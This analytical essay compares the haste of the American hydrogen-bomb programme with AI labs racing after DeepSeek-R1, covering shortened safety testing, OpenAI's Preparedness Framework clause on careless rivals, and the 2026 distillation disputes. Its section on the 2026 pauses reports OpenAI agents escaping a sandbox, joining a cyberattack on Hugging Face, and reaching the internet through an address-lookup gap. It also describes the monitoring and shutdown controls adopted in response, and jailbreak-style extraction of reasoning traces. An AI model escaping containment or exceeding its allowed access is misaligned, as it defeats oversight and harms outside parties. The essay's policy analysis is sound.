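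Hirsch and Mathews admit that nobody knows whether Moscow did the same. Soviet weapons scientists later denied it, and wrote that in 1952 they could not yet collect and analyze such debris well enough. If Bethe was right, though, the American rush to test gave away the secret that Fuchs had been unable to steal. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, had feared this and wanted to postpone the Mike test.

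### What the hurry cost

In its plan for 1950, Los Alamos replaced some of its usual model testing and theoretical calculation with full-scale explosions in the Pacific. It described this as a gamble on faster progress and accepted that more tests would fail.

The worst failure was the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb exploded with 15, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the fuel, a solid lithium compound in which 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The scientists underestimated how much this mixture would add to the explosion because they expected the remaining lithium to contribute very little.

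Fallout covered 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum. It contaminated people on nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which nobody had noticed in the area. One of the fishermen died within months. The authorities evacuated three atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

Haste is a plausible part of the explanation. A slower programme would have had more time to measure how all the lithium behaved, or to try a smaller device first. But physicists can overlook a reaction even when they are not rushed, and the harm also depended on the decision to test so close to inhabited islands.

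The hurry also affected the first usable weapons. In June 1952, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, the Commission and the Defense Department set up a team to provide an "emergency capability", meaning a few bombs that the air force could use before engineers had finished developing them. The air force had the first of these in 1954. By most accounts the early models lacked the parachute that later gave crews more time to escape. They also had no mechanism for keeping the fissile core out of the bomb until the aircraft was in flight, so a crash on takeoff was more likely to cause a nuclear explosion.

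Haste probably explains why the early hydrogen bombs had no parachutes and no way for the crew to insert the core in flight. Parachutes were ordinary technology, some atomic bombs already allowed in-flight insertion, and engineers added both features to later hydrogen bombs. The early bombs also lacked code locks against unauthorized use and explosives that resist fire and impact, but haste does not explain this, because no American nuclear weapon had either until the 1960s at the earliest.

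The programme also took resources from other projects. Lee DuBridge, a member of the General Advisory Committee, estimated in December 1949 that each Super would use material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. In March 1950 the Commission indefinitely postponed a reactor that was meant to generate electricity and make its own fuel, and moved most of the laboratory's effort to weapons production. Hewlett and Duncan make clear that officials also thought the reactor's design weak and its price, over $36 million, too high, so the bomb programme may only have hastened the reactor's end.

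### How long the new lead lasted

The answer depends on which tests one compares.

| Lead | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | First US test, July 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 49 |
| True hydrogen bomb | Mike, November 1952 | Soviet test, November 1955 | 37 |
| Hydrogen bomb an aircraft could carry | Castle Bravo, March 1954 | Soviet test, November 1955 | 21 |
| Mike against a partial equivalent | Mike, November 1952 | Soviet test, August 1953 | 9 |

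The usual figure for the US lead is 37 months, the time between the first true American and Soviet hydrogen bombs. That is a year less than the atomic monopoly had lasted, and it still somewhat overstates the lead, because Mike was a refrigerated installation the size of a small building, which no aircraft could have carried. The solid fuel used in the Bravo test needed no refrigeration, so that test is a fairer starting point for a usable weapon. Measured from Bravo, the lead was under two years.

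The nine-month gap between Mike and the Soviet test of August 1953 understates the American lead. Bethe chaired the committee that analyzed the fallout from that test, and concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb. The device was also slightly less powerful than a pure fission bomb that the United States had tested two weeks after Mike.

### The case for holding back

The General Advisory Committee advised Truman's government to respond to the Soviet test by building up its existing generation of weapons rather than developing the hydrogen bomb. It wanted more plutonium and uranium, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and work on "boosters", which are atomic bombs with a little fusion fuel added.

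The committee gave a determined effort to build the Super a better than even chance of success within five years, and Los Alamos succeeded less than three years after Truman's order. The committee's main objection was moral. It thought a weapon with no upper limit on its explosive power would be useful mostly for killing the populations of cities, and six members wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide".

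They also argued that an American Super would not stop the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. In December most of the committee also endorsed the view that American work on the weapon would inevitably help the Soviets with theirs. In a separate statement, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

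Supporters of the Super replied that Moscow would build it anyway. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see how anyone would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Later evidence supports him. Soviet physicists were already working on fusion weapons in 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design them, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American abstention for a trick or a sign of weakness. The committee also thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have the bomb within a decade, but they had it in six years.

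This refutes the hope that Moscow would have followed an American example of restraint. It is weaker evidence against the argument that atomic bombs were enough. Suppose the United States had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 before starting, and had then taken 33 months, as it did from Truman's first order to Mike. It would have tested its own hydrogen bomb in May 1956, six months after the Soviet test of November 1955. The gap could have been longer, because the breakthrough of 1951 was partly luck. It could also have been shorter, or there might have been no gap, since York thought that without Mike the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later.

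In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York considered the committee's advice basically correct in hindsight. He had been the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, so he was not hostile to such weapons.

The disagreement is mainly about what the Soviet Union could have done with a short period as the only country with the hydrogen bomb. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategic review from April 1950, predicted that this would greatly increase the risk of Soviet pressure on the free world or an attack on the United States. It also predicted that an American lead would let Washington put more pressure on Moscow for a time. Washington then had that lead for three years, and it is hard to name a concession it won with the hydrogen bomb that it could not have won with its atomic bombs. A Soviet lead of six months, against a country with a much larger atomic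 stockpile, would probably not have achieved much more.

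## OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1: no lawsuit, earlier releases and shorter testing

In January 2025 OpenAI was in a much milder version of the position the United States had been in after Fuchs. A Chinese rival, DeepSeek, had roughly matched OpenAI's best public model, and OpenAI suspected it had done so partly by copying. OpenAI did not sue. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised to bring releases forward, and by April people who tested its models were complaining that they had days for work that used to take months.

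Much of OpenAI's hurry began before DeepSeek's model came out, so the alleged copying can explain at most part of the cut in safety testing. The alleged copying was also distillation, so DeepSeek never had OpenAI's weights, and OpenAI was already preparing a stronger model.

### What OpenAI said

On January 20, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 scored about as well on mathematics and coding tests as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown to the public four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and charged far less than OpenAI for access.

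Altman responded on the evening of January 27 in a post reproduced in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Without mentioning copying, he called R1 impressive, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

Two days later, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms of service bar customers from using distillation to build competing models, and according to The Hill the company was investigating whether DeepSeek had "improperly distilled" its models. Altman said, "People will distill our models," and added, "Whatever, that's fine."

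On February 3, Altman told reporters in Tokyo that OpenAI had "no plans to sue DeepSeek right now", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's Altman says no plans to sue China's DeepSeek*. He said the company would just go on building great products and lead the world in what its models could do, which amounts to a policy of absorbing the loss.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
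| January 27 | Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
| January 29 | The Financial Times reports OpenAI's suspicion of distillation |
| January 31 | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| February 3 | OpenAI presents deep research in Tokyo, and Altman rules out a lawsuit for now |
| February 27 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
| April 11 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shortened its safety testing |
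| April 15 | OpenAI publishes a revised Preparedness Framework |
| April 16 | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |

### Whether any release came early

OpenAI released a lot in these three months, but no model clearly came out sooner because of R1. Altman had announced on January 17, three days before R1 appeared, that o3-mini was final and would ship in about two weeks, and it shipped on that schedule.

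BGR guessed that Altman meant o3, the larger model, which OpenAI had unveiled in December. But OpenAI did not release o3 until April. In February Altman said that OpenAI would fold o3 into a later system, GPT-5, instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision at the start of April.

Deep research, a tool that writes detailed reports, is a better candidate for a release that OpenAI moved up. Dawn's *OpenAI announces new ‘deep research’ tool for ChatGPT* (2025) linked the tool's launch to competition from DeepSeek. OpenAI could have brought the launch forward by days or weeks, but it must have built most of the tool before Altman made his promise.

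Altman thought R1 had hurt OpenAI's position. Pastor's *Sam Altman says he was wrong about open source* reports that he admitted in a question session on Reddit that the company had lost some of its lead, so the pressure on OpenAI was real. But a developer can bring forward only what is nearly finished, and the promise of earlier releases is much better documented than the releases themselves. Truman's second order on the hydrogen bomb had the same problem.

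### Why OpenAI did not sue

Altman gave only a commercial reason for not suing, saying that OpenAI would do fine by building better models. OpenAI may also have had other reasons. R1's weights were already on thousands of computers, and no court could recall them. An American judgment would have been hard to enforce in China, and a trial could have forced OpenAI to explain how it detects copying.

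OpenAI was also open to the charge of doing what it complained about, much as Clapper said of American spies. The New York Times and many authors were suing it for training its models on their work without permission. OpenAI was defending this as fair use, so it would have found it awkward to argue in court that DeepSeek was not allowed to learn from OpenAI's outputs.

OpenAI did not sue DeepSeek, but in March 2025 it urged the White House to consider restrictions on Chinese-made models and described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also limited how many employees could see sensitive projects, moved some of its technology onto offline computers and blocked internet connections by default. According to the report, R1 had sped up this work. These measures protect weights and research secrets but do little against distillation.

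### What happened to testing

On April 11 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the report the same morning. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the account to eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and others at outside groups that test its models. Some evaluators had less than a week, whereas those testing GPT-4 in 2023 had six months. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", said one current tester, whose comment was repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

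Fewer details came out about which tests were affected. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short summary on a personal website, mentions gaps in testing for misuse, especially for help with biological weapons. OpenAI also often tested earlier versions of a model rather than the final one.

The gap in misuse testing matters most for theft. To learn how dangerous a model could be if misused, testers fine-tune a copy on dangerous material, such as virology, and then test what it can do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model. A thief who has the weights can fine-tune the model the same way, so a developer that skips the test will not know what the thief has gained.

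OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, requires tests to match the access an attacker is likely to have. For example, testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. A developer that took theft seriously would do the same for models whose weights it plans to keep secret.

OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become shorter. It told the newspaper that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days later, similarly argues that tests have to keep up because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major training run. It adds that experts will still carry out slower "deep dives".

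This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with GPT-4. A company that releases a model every month or two cannot test each one for six months, and a modest update to a model that has already passed its tests needs less checking than a new generation. METR, an independent evaluator, had about three weeks with o3, so not every tester had only days.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint itself, because automated tests are best at finding dangers that somebody has already thought of. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with only a week would have missed them, however efficient the software was.

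### Copying or ordinary competition

The press reports leave the cause of the hurry unclear. TechBriefly and City AM were retelling the same article, but TechBriefly attributes the hurry to competition, particularly from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, while City AM names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI and leaves out DeepSeek.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet the May launch date its leaders had set, eight months before R1 came out. OpenAI was already cutting its testing when its main worry was Google, so R1 can at most have made the cuts deeper.

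Copying can explain even less of OpenAI's extra haste than R1 can. Copying's share is roughly the fraction of that haste that would not have happened without R1, multiplied by the fraction of R1's competitive strength that came from copying OpenAI. Nobody knows either fraction, but if both were half, copying would account for about a quarter of the extra haste.

There are reasons to think *q* was below a half. DeepSeek's published account credits R1's reasoning mostly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. In September 2025 the company denied in the journal Nature that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it accepted that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. DeepSeek and OpenAI each have an obvious interest in their own version. The much larger distillation campaigns that American companies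 alleged in 2026 may also have mattered more than anything DeepSeek did for R1.

With stolen weights, *q* would be close to 1, because the thief would have the same model as the victim. The share of haste due to the theft would then depend almost entirely on *p*, and so on which other developers were competing. A theft would greatly change the incentives of a developer with no other close rival. It would have changed OpenAI's incentives less, because OpenAI already had close rivals in Google and Anthropic.

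### The clause about less careful rivals

The revised Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI a formal way to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. The framework covers biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

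The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
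- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

By this marginal-risk reasoning, OpenAI prevents less harm than it used to by refusing dangerous help if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. The third condition is supposed to stop the resulting "race to the bottom", since two developers cannot keep undercutting each other if each must stay stricter than the other.

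DeepSeek's R1 probably did not prompt the clause. Anthropic had put a similar provision in its own policy in October 2024, three months before R1 came out.

### Whether a stolen model would meet the conditions

Suppose a thief steals an OpenAI model that the company has already rated High for cyber capability, then runs it without safeguards. The consequences depend largely on whether the thief keeps the model secret or publishes the weights.

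| Requirement | Thief uses the model in secret | Thief publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier developer has developed or released it | Doubtful | Yes, if the thief is a frontier developer |
| High or Critical capability | Yes | Yes |
| No comparable safeguards | Probably | Yes |
| Rigorous confirmation | Very hard | Easy |
| No meaningful rise in overall risk | No | Possibly, for the stolen model only |
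| Public acknowledgement | Would probably reveal the theft | Costs little |
| OpenAI still stricter than the thief | Easy | Easy |

The clause's wording fits theft poorly. A thief has not developed the model in any normal sense, and an intelligence agency is not a frontier developer. A thief that uses the model privately has not released it, and OpenAI's summary of the clause mentions only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system, which would exclude secret use. OpenAI's leaders could read the clause broadly enough to cover theft, but that would go beyond its normal meaning.

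Theft makes only the rival system's capability easier to assess, because OpenAI would already have its own test results for the model. OpenAI could also be fairly confident that the stolen copy had weaker safeguards. Its monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they wouldn't apply to the copy, and a thief can fine-tune away much of the model's tendency to refuse.

The condition on overall risk largely determines whether OpenAI can justify removing its safeguards. Suppose 100 people want to use the model for cyberattacks and the safeguards stop 90 of them. If the weights are public and 80 percent of those 90 can run a copy, removing the safeguards helps only the other 18. If the thief keeps the model to itself, removing them helps all 90, so OpenAI has no excuse for doing it.

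The calculation does not support acceleration either. A victim trying to regain its lead hurries to release a successor, which the thief does not have. Removing the successor's safeguards would again help all 90, this time with a more dangerous model. The thief's carelessness also does not reduce the chance that the victim's new model will misbehave during training. The clause could therefore justify looser safeguards on a model that has already leaked to everyone, but almost no loosening on its successor.

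A dishonest reading is possible because OpenAI would be judging its own case, with a group of its safety staff making recommendations and its leadership deciding. The promise to stay stricter than the rival doesn't prevent this, since almost any safeguard would be stricter than those of a rival that has none.

OpenAI may not need the clause. The same safety group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly. The clause also applies to safeguards, not testing. The framework requires automated tests before each covered deployment but sets no minimum time for them, so the cuts to testing time that the Financial Times described in April 2025 broke none of its rules.

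### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat rivals

Anthropic's October 2024 provision was looser in some ways. It applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic did not promise to stay stricter than the other developer.

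Anthropic went further in February 2026, when Time reported that a new version of the policy dropped the company's promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader in the race and also thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A theft could undo that commitment, because Anthropic might no longer consider itself the leader if its best model had just been stolen.

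Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Google's own adoption may depend on what others do. The framework sets no specific trigger and no duty to announce a change.

OpenAI's 2025 text is therefore the strictest of the three about how a developer may respond to a careless rival, but it may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models approached or reached dangers that were only hypothetical in the old text.

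### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet. Hundreds of them then took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20, shut it down, and paused some training for two weeks late that month.

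OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller runs and customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

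A new model, Astra, was the other reason for slowing down. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Instead, OpenAI let Astra work continue where it met new security requirements and paused the many jobs that did not. OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached this level, but it did not do so in time.

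The new controls soon failed. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web got through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

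OpenAI later adopted stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the rules of November 18, OpenAI trains its frontier models offline, automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

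OpenAI did all this while Anthropic and Google were about level with it and Chinese developers were roughly six months behind. The two pauses total 25 days, or about 14 percent of a six-month lead. The actual delay could be shorter, because much of the work continued during the first pause, or longer, because the biggest run waited longer. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

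Monitoring may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If half of a developer's research computing goes to running such models, the same chips would do about 17 percent less of that work, and about 8 percent less research overall. If progress slowed in proportion, the developer would lose a month every year, slightly more than both pauses together. This estimate is probably too high, since progress depends on more than chips.

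Some of the spending would also help prevent theft. OpenAI's new controls isolate its research machines from the internet, reduce standing access privileges and continuously test the boundaries with simulated attacks. A network that a model cannot escape is also harder to smuggle weights out of. A developer hardening itself after a theft would want many of the same controls, so it would not always have to choose between spending on security and spending on safety.

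Still, a victim of theft would be under different pressure. In 2026 the danger came from OpenAI's own agents, in public, and stopping them was the obvious response. OpenAI's rivals were also facing questions, as Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. After a theft, the danger would appear to come from the thief, and pausing would seem to give the thief more time. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since described its pause of training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, and it wants other developers to accept common limits so that no one has to hold back alone.

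## The American response to the mass copying of AI models in 2026

A year after OpenAI chose not to sue DeepSeek, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation on a much larger scale. They responded mostly by publicly naming the developers and describing their methods, and by hardening defenses against copying. Officials also threatened penalties, but apparently none aimed at distillation had taken effect by mid-November.

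| Date in 2026 | Measure | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies and describes its defenses | Exposure, hardening |
| April 22 | A House committee advances a bill to allow sanctions | Punishment (proposed) |
| April 23 | The White House issues a memorandum on distillation | Exposure, hardening |
| June | President Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster and to protect models from distillation | Acceleration (of use only), hardening |
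| June 17 | Reuters reports that the administration has held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist | Punishment (withheld, on another charge) |
| July 21 | The treasury secretary threatens sanctions | Punishment (threatened) |
| September | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies | Exposure, hardening |
| October | Anthropic adds safeguards for its models' reasoning | Hardening |

### Sixteen million exchanges

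Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, the company's family of models, to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1 percent. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

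A copier can train on the stronger model's answers directly and can have that model produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides scores that a model can be trained to raise.

The most sought-after material is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. A weaker model can learn more from the working than from the answer alone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, companies typically hide the full trace from users for this reason. DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

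Anthropic said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. If accurate, this is much better evidence than OpenAI offered against DeepSeek in 2025. But Anthropic published totals and conclusions rather than the underlying records, and it used the disclosure to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

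### What the government alleged

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum that Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* identifies as NSTM-4. Asia Times quotes him as describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, that used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

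Kratsios had accused foreign entities of misusing accounts, but Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described them breaking into American networks to extract the models themselves. Some readers could easily have concluded that model weights had been stolen.

In the memorandum, the government promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, but it announced no penalties. IAPS, a think tank that had called in March for government intervention, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the White House still needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the chip access that makes distillation possible.

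In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The advisory lists the American models each company is accused of copying, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

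The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

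The detail in the advisory is less reliable than it looks. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when only some of the GPT-4 models on the list were available. It later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the list is poor evidence about the original R1. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

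### Making copying harder

Catching copiers one account at a time doesn't work well. Sixteen and a half million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average about 690 each, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds sending variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. The three agencies suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer would normally generate.

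Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which copiers had exploited most. It also began sharing technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing matters because copiers spread their requests over several providers, so each sees only part of the campaign. A critical commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes American developers coordinating against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, and calls the whole response a sign of American unease about China's progress.

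A developer can also make its answers less useful to a copier. Anthropic said in February that it was working on this, and the agencies recommend subtly altering the responses sent to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A customer who is visibly banned can at least complain. The objection is serious because copiers are rare. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 90 percent of copiers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers, so about eleven in twelve of the people receiving altered answers would have done nothing wrong.

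In October Anthropic added further protections for its reasoning traces. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the company introduced a function called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. It also separated its older and newer models more strictly.

None of these measures can completely stop the copying while the models stay on sale. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in June that existing defenses were insufficient, and noted that developers can use copied outputs in several stages of training. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that nobody could enforce a total ban on distillation.

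### Penalties proposed and withheld

The main proposal in Congress was the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House member introduced on April 15 and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to sanction them. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

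The administration made its clearest threat in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on July 21 that the government could sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on theft. The next day the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Rumors then spread that the Commerce Department would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that American suppliers can't sell to without a licence, which is hard to get. Zhou found that the department had not listed any developers over distillation by mid-October, and Hansen was still asking for such listings a month later.

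The administration had already held back one penalty against DeepSeek. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration then held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) connects the delay to Trump's meeting with President Xi. Experts cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a positive signal for relations.

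Officials showed restraint here, because they had a penalty ready and chose not to use it. The episode shows that the administration would spare an accused copier for diplomatic reasons, much as the Obama administration drafted sanctions before Xi's visit in 2015 and never imposed them. But it doesn't show that anyone decided to leave copying unpunished, because DeepSeek was accused of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and the committee had approved the listing before the 2026 disclosures.

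The Next Web noted that the April memorandum came three weeks before a summit between Trump and Xi planned for May 14, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) said Trump was likely to seek economic concessions there. The timing is also suggestive, but neither article reports that officials had prepared penalties for distillation and held them back because of the summit.

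Diplomacy also didn't stop every penalty. The Pentagon expanded its own blacklist of Chinese companies in June, weeks after the summit (Shi, 2026, *How will the Pentagon’s expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi’s US visit?*). In July Beijing complained that Washington had misused its power by blacklisting more than 60 Chinese companies despite the goodwill from the summit (Seth, 2026, *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms*).

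Officials had other reasons to hesitate. Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and that academics commonly distill commercial models for research. A penalty would therefore have to target the false accounts and other deception rather than the training method, as Fedasiuk recommends. Many American software developers also rely on cheap Chinese models and lobbied against restricting them.

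### Whether the copying stopped

If the US government is right, being caught and publicly named by Anthropic did little to deter Moonshot, which went on to copy a better model. Anthropic named the company in February, and the White House issued its general warning in April. By July the government was accusing Moonshot of having copied Fable, using a sophisticated platform built to avoid detection. The September advisory repeats that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable.

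Other Chinese organizations also kept using American models' outputs. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of these outputs. Some of these uses may be legitimate, so the finding covers more than secret distillation.

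There is better evidence that hardening slowed the copiers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed that date partly because defenses against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company still hoped to finish by the end of the year, until new US restrictions on overseas computing threatened to delay the release to early 2027 or later.

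Before the chip rule, the delay was at most about two months, and the defenses caused only part of it. The chip rule could add as much again or more. Moonshot fears that the interval between its major releases could double from six months to a year, but this fear also concerns computing power, so it isn't evidence of the value of account checks. All these details come from anonymous sources, only one of whom blamed the defenses. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

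### How much a copy is worth

Kratsios and the three agencies gave different impressions of how much of a model's performance distillation transfers. Kratsios wrote that copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but that they let foreign companies release models that appear comparable at a fraction of the cost. The agencies treated distillation as the core of Chinese AI development and cited the scale of the campaigns as evidence.

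The amount of copied text is weak evidence of how good the copiers' models would have been without it. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions. Ten billion copied tokens would be a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token training set. They could still matter a great deal, because copiers choose them carefully and use many of them late in training, when a model learns to reason and to work as an agent.

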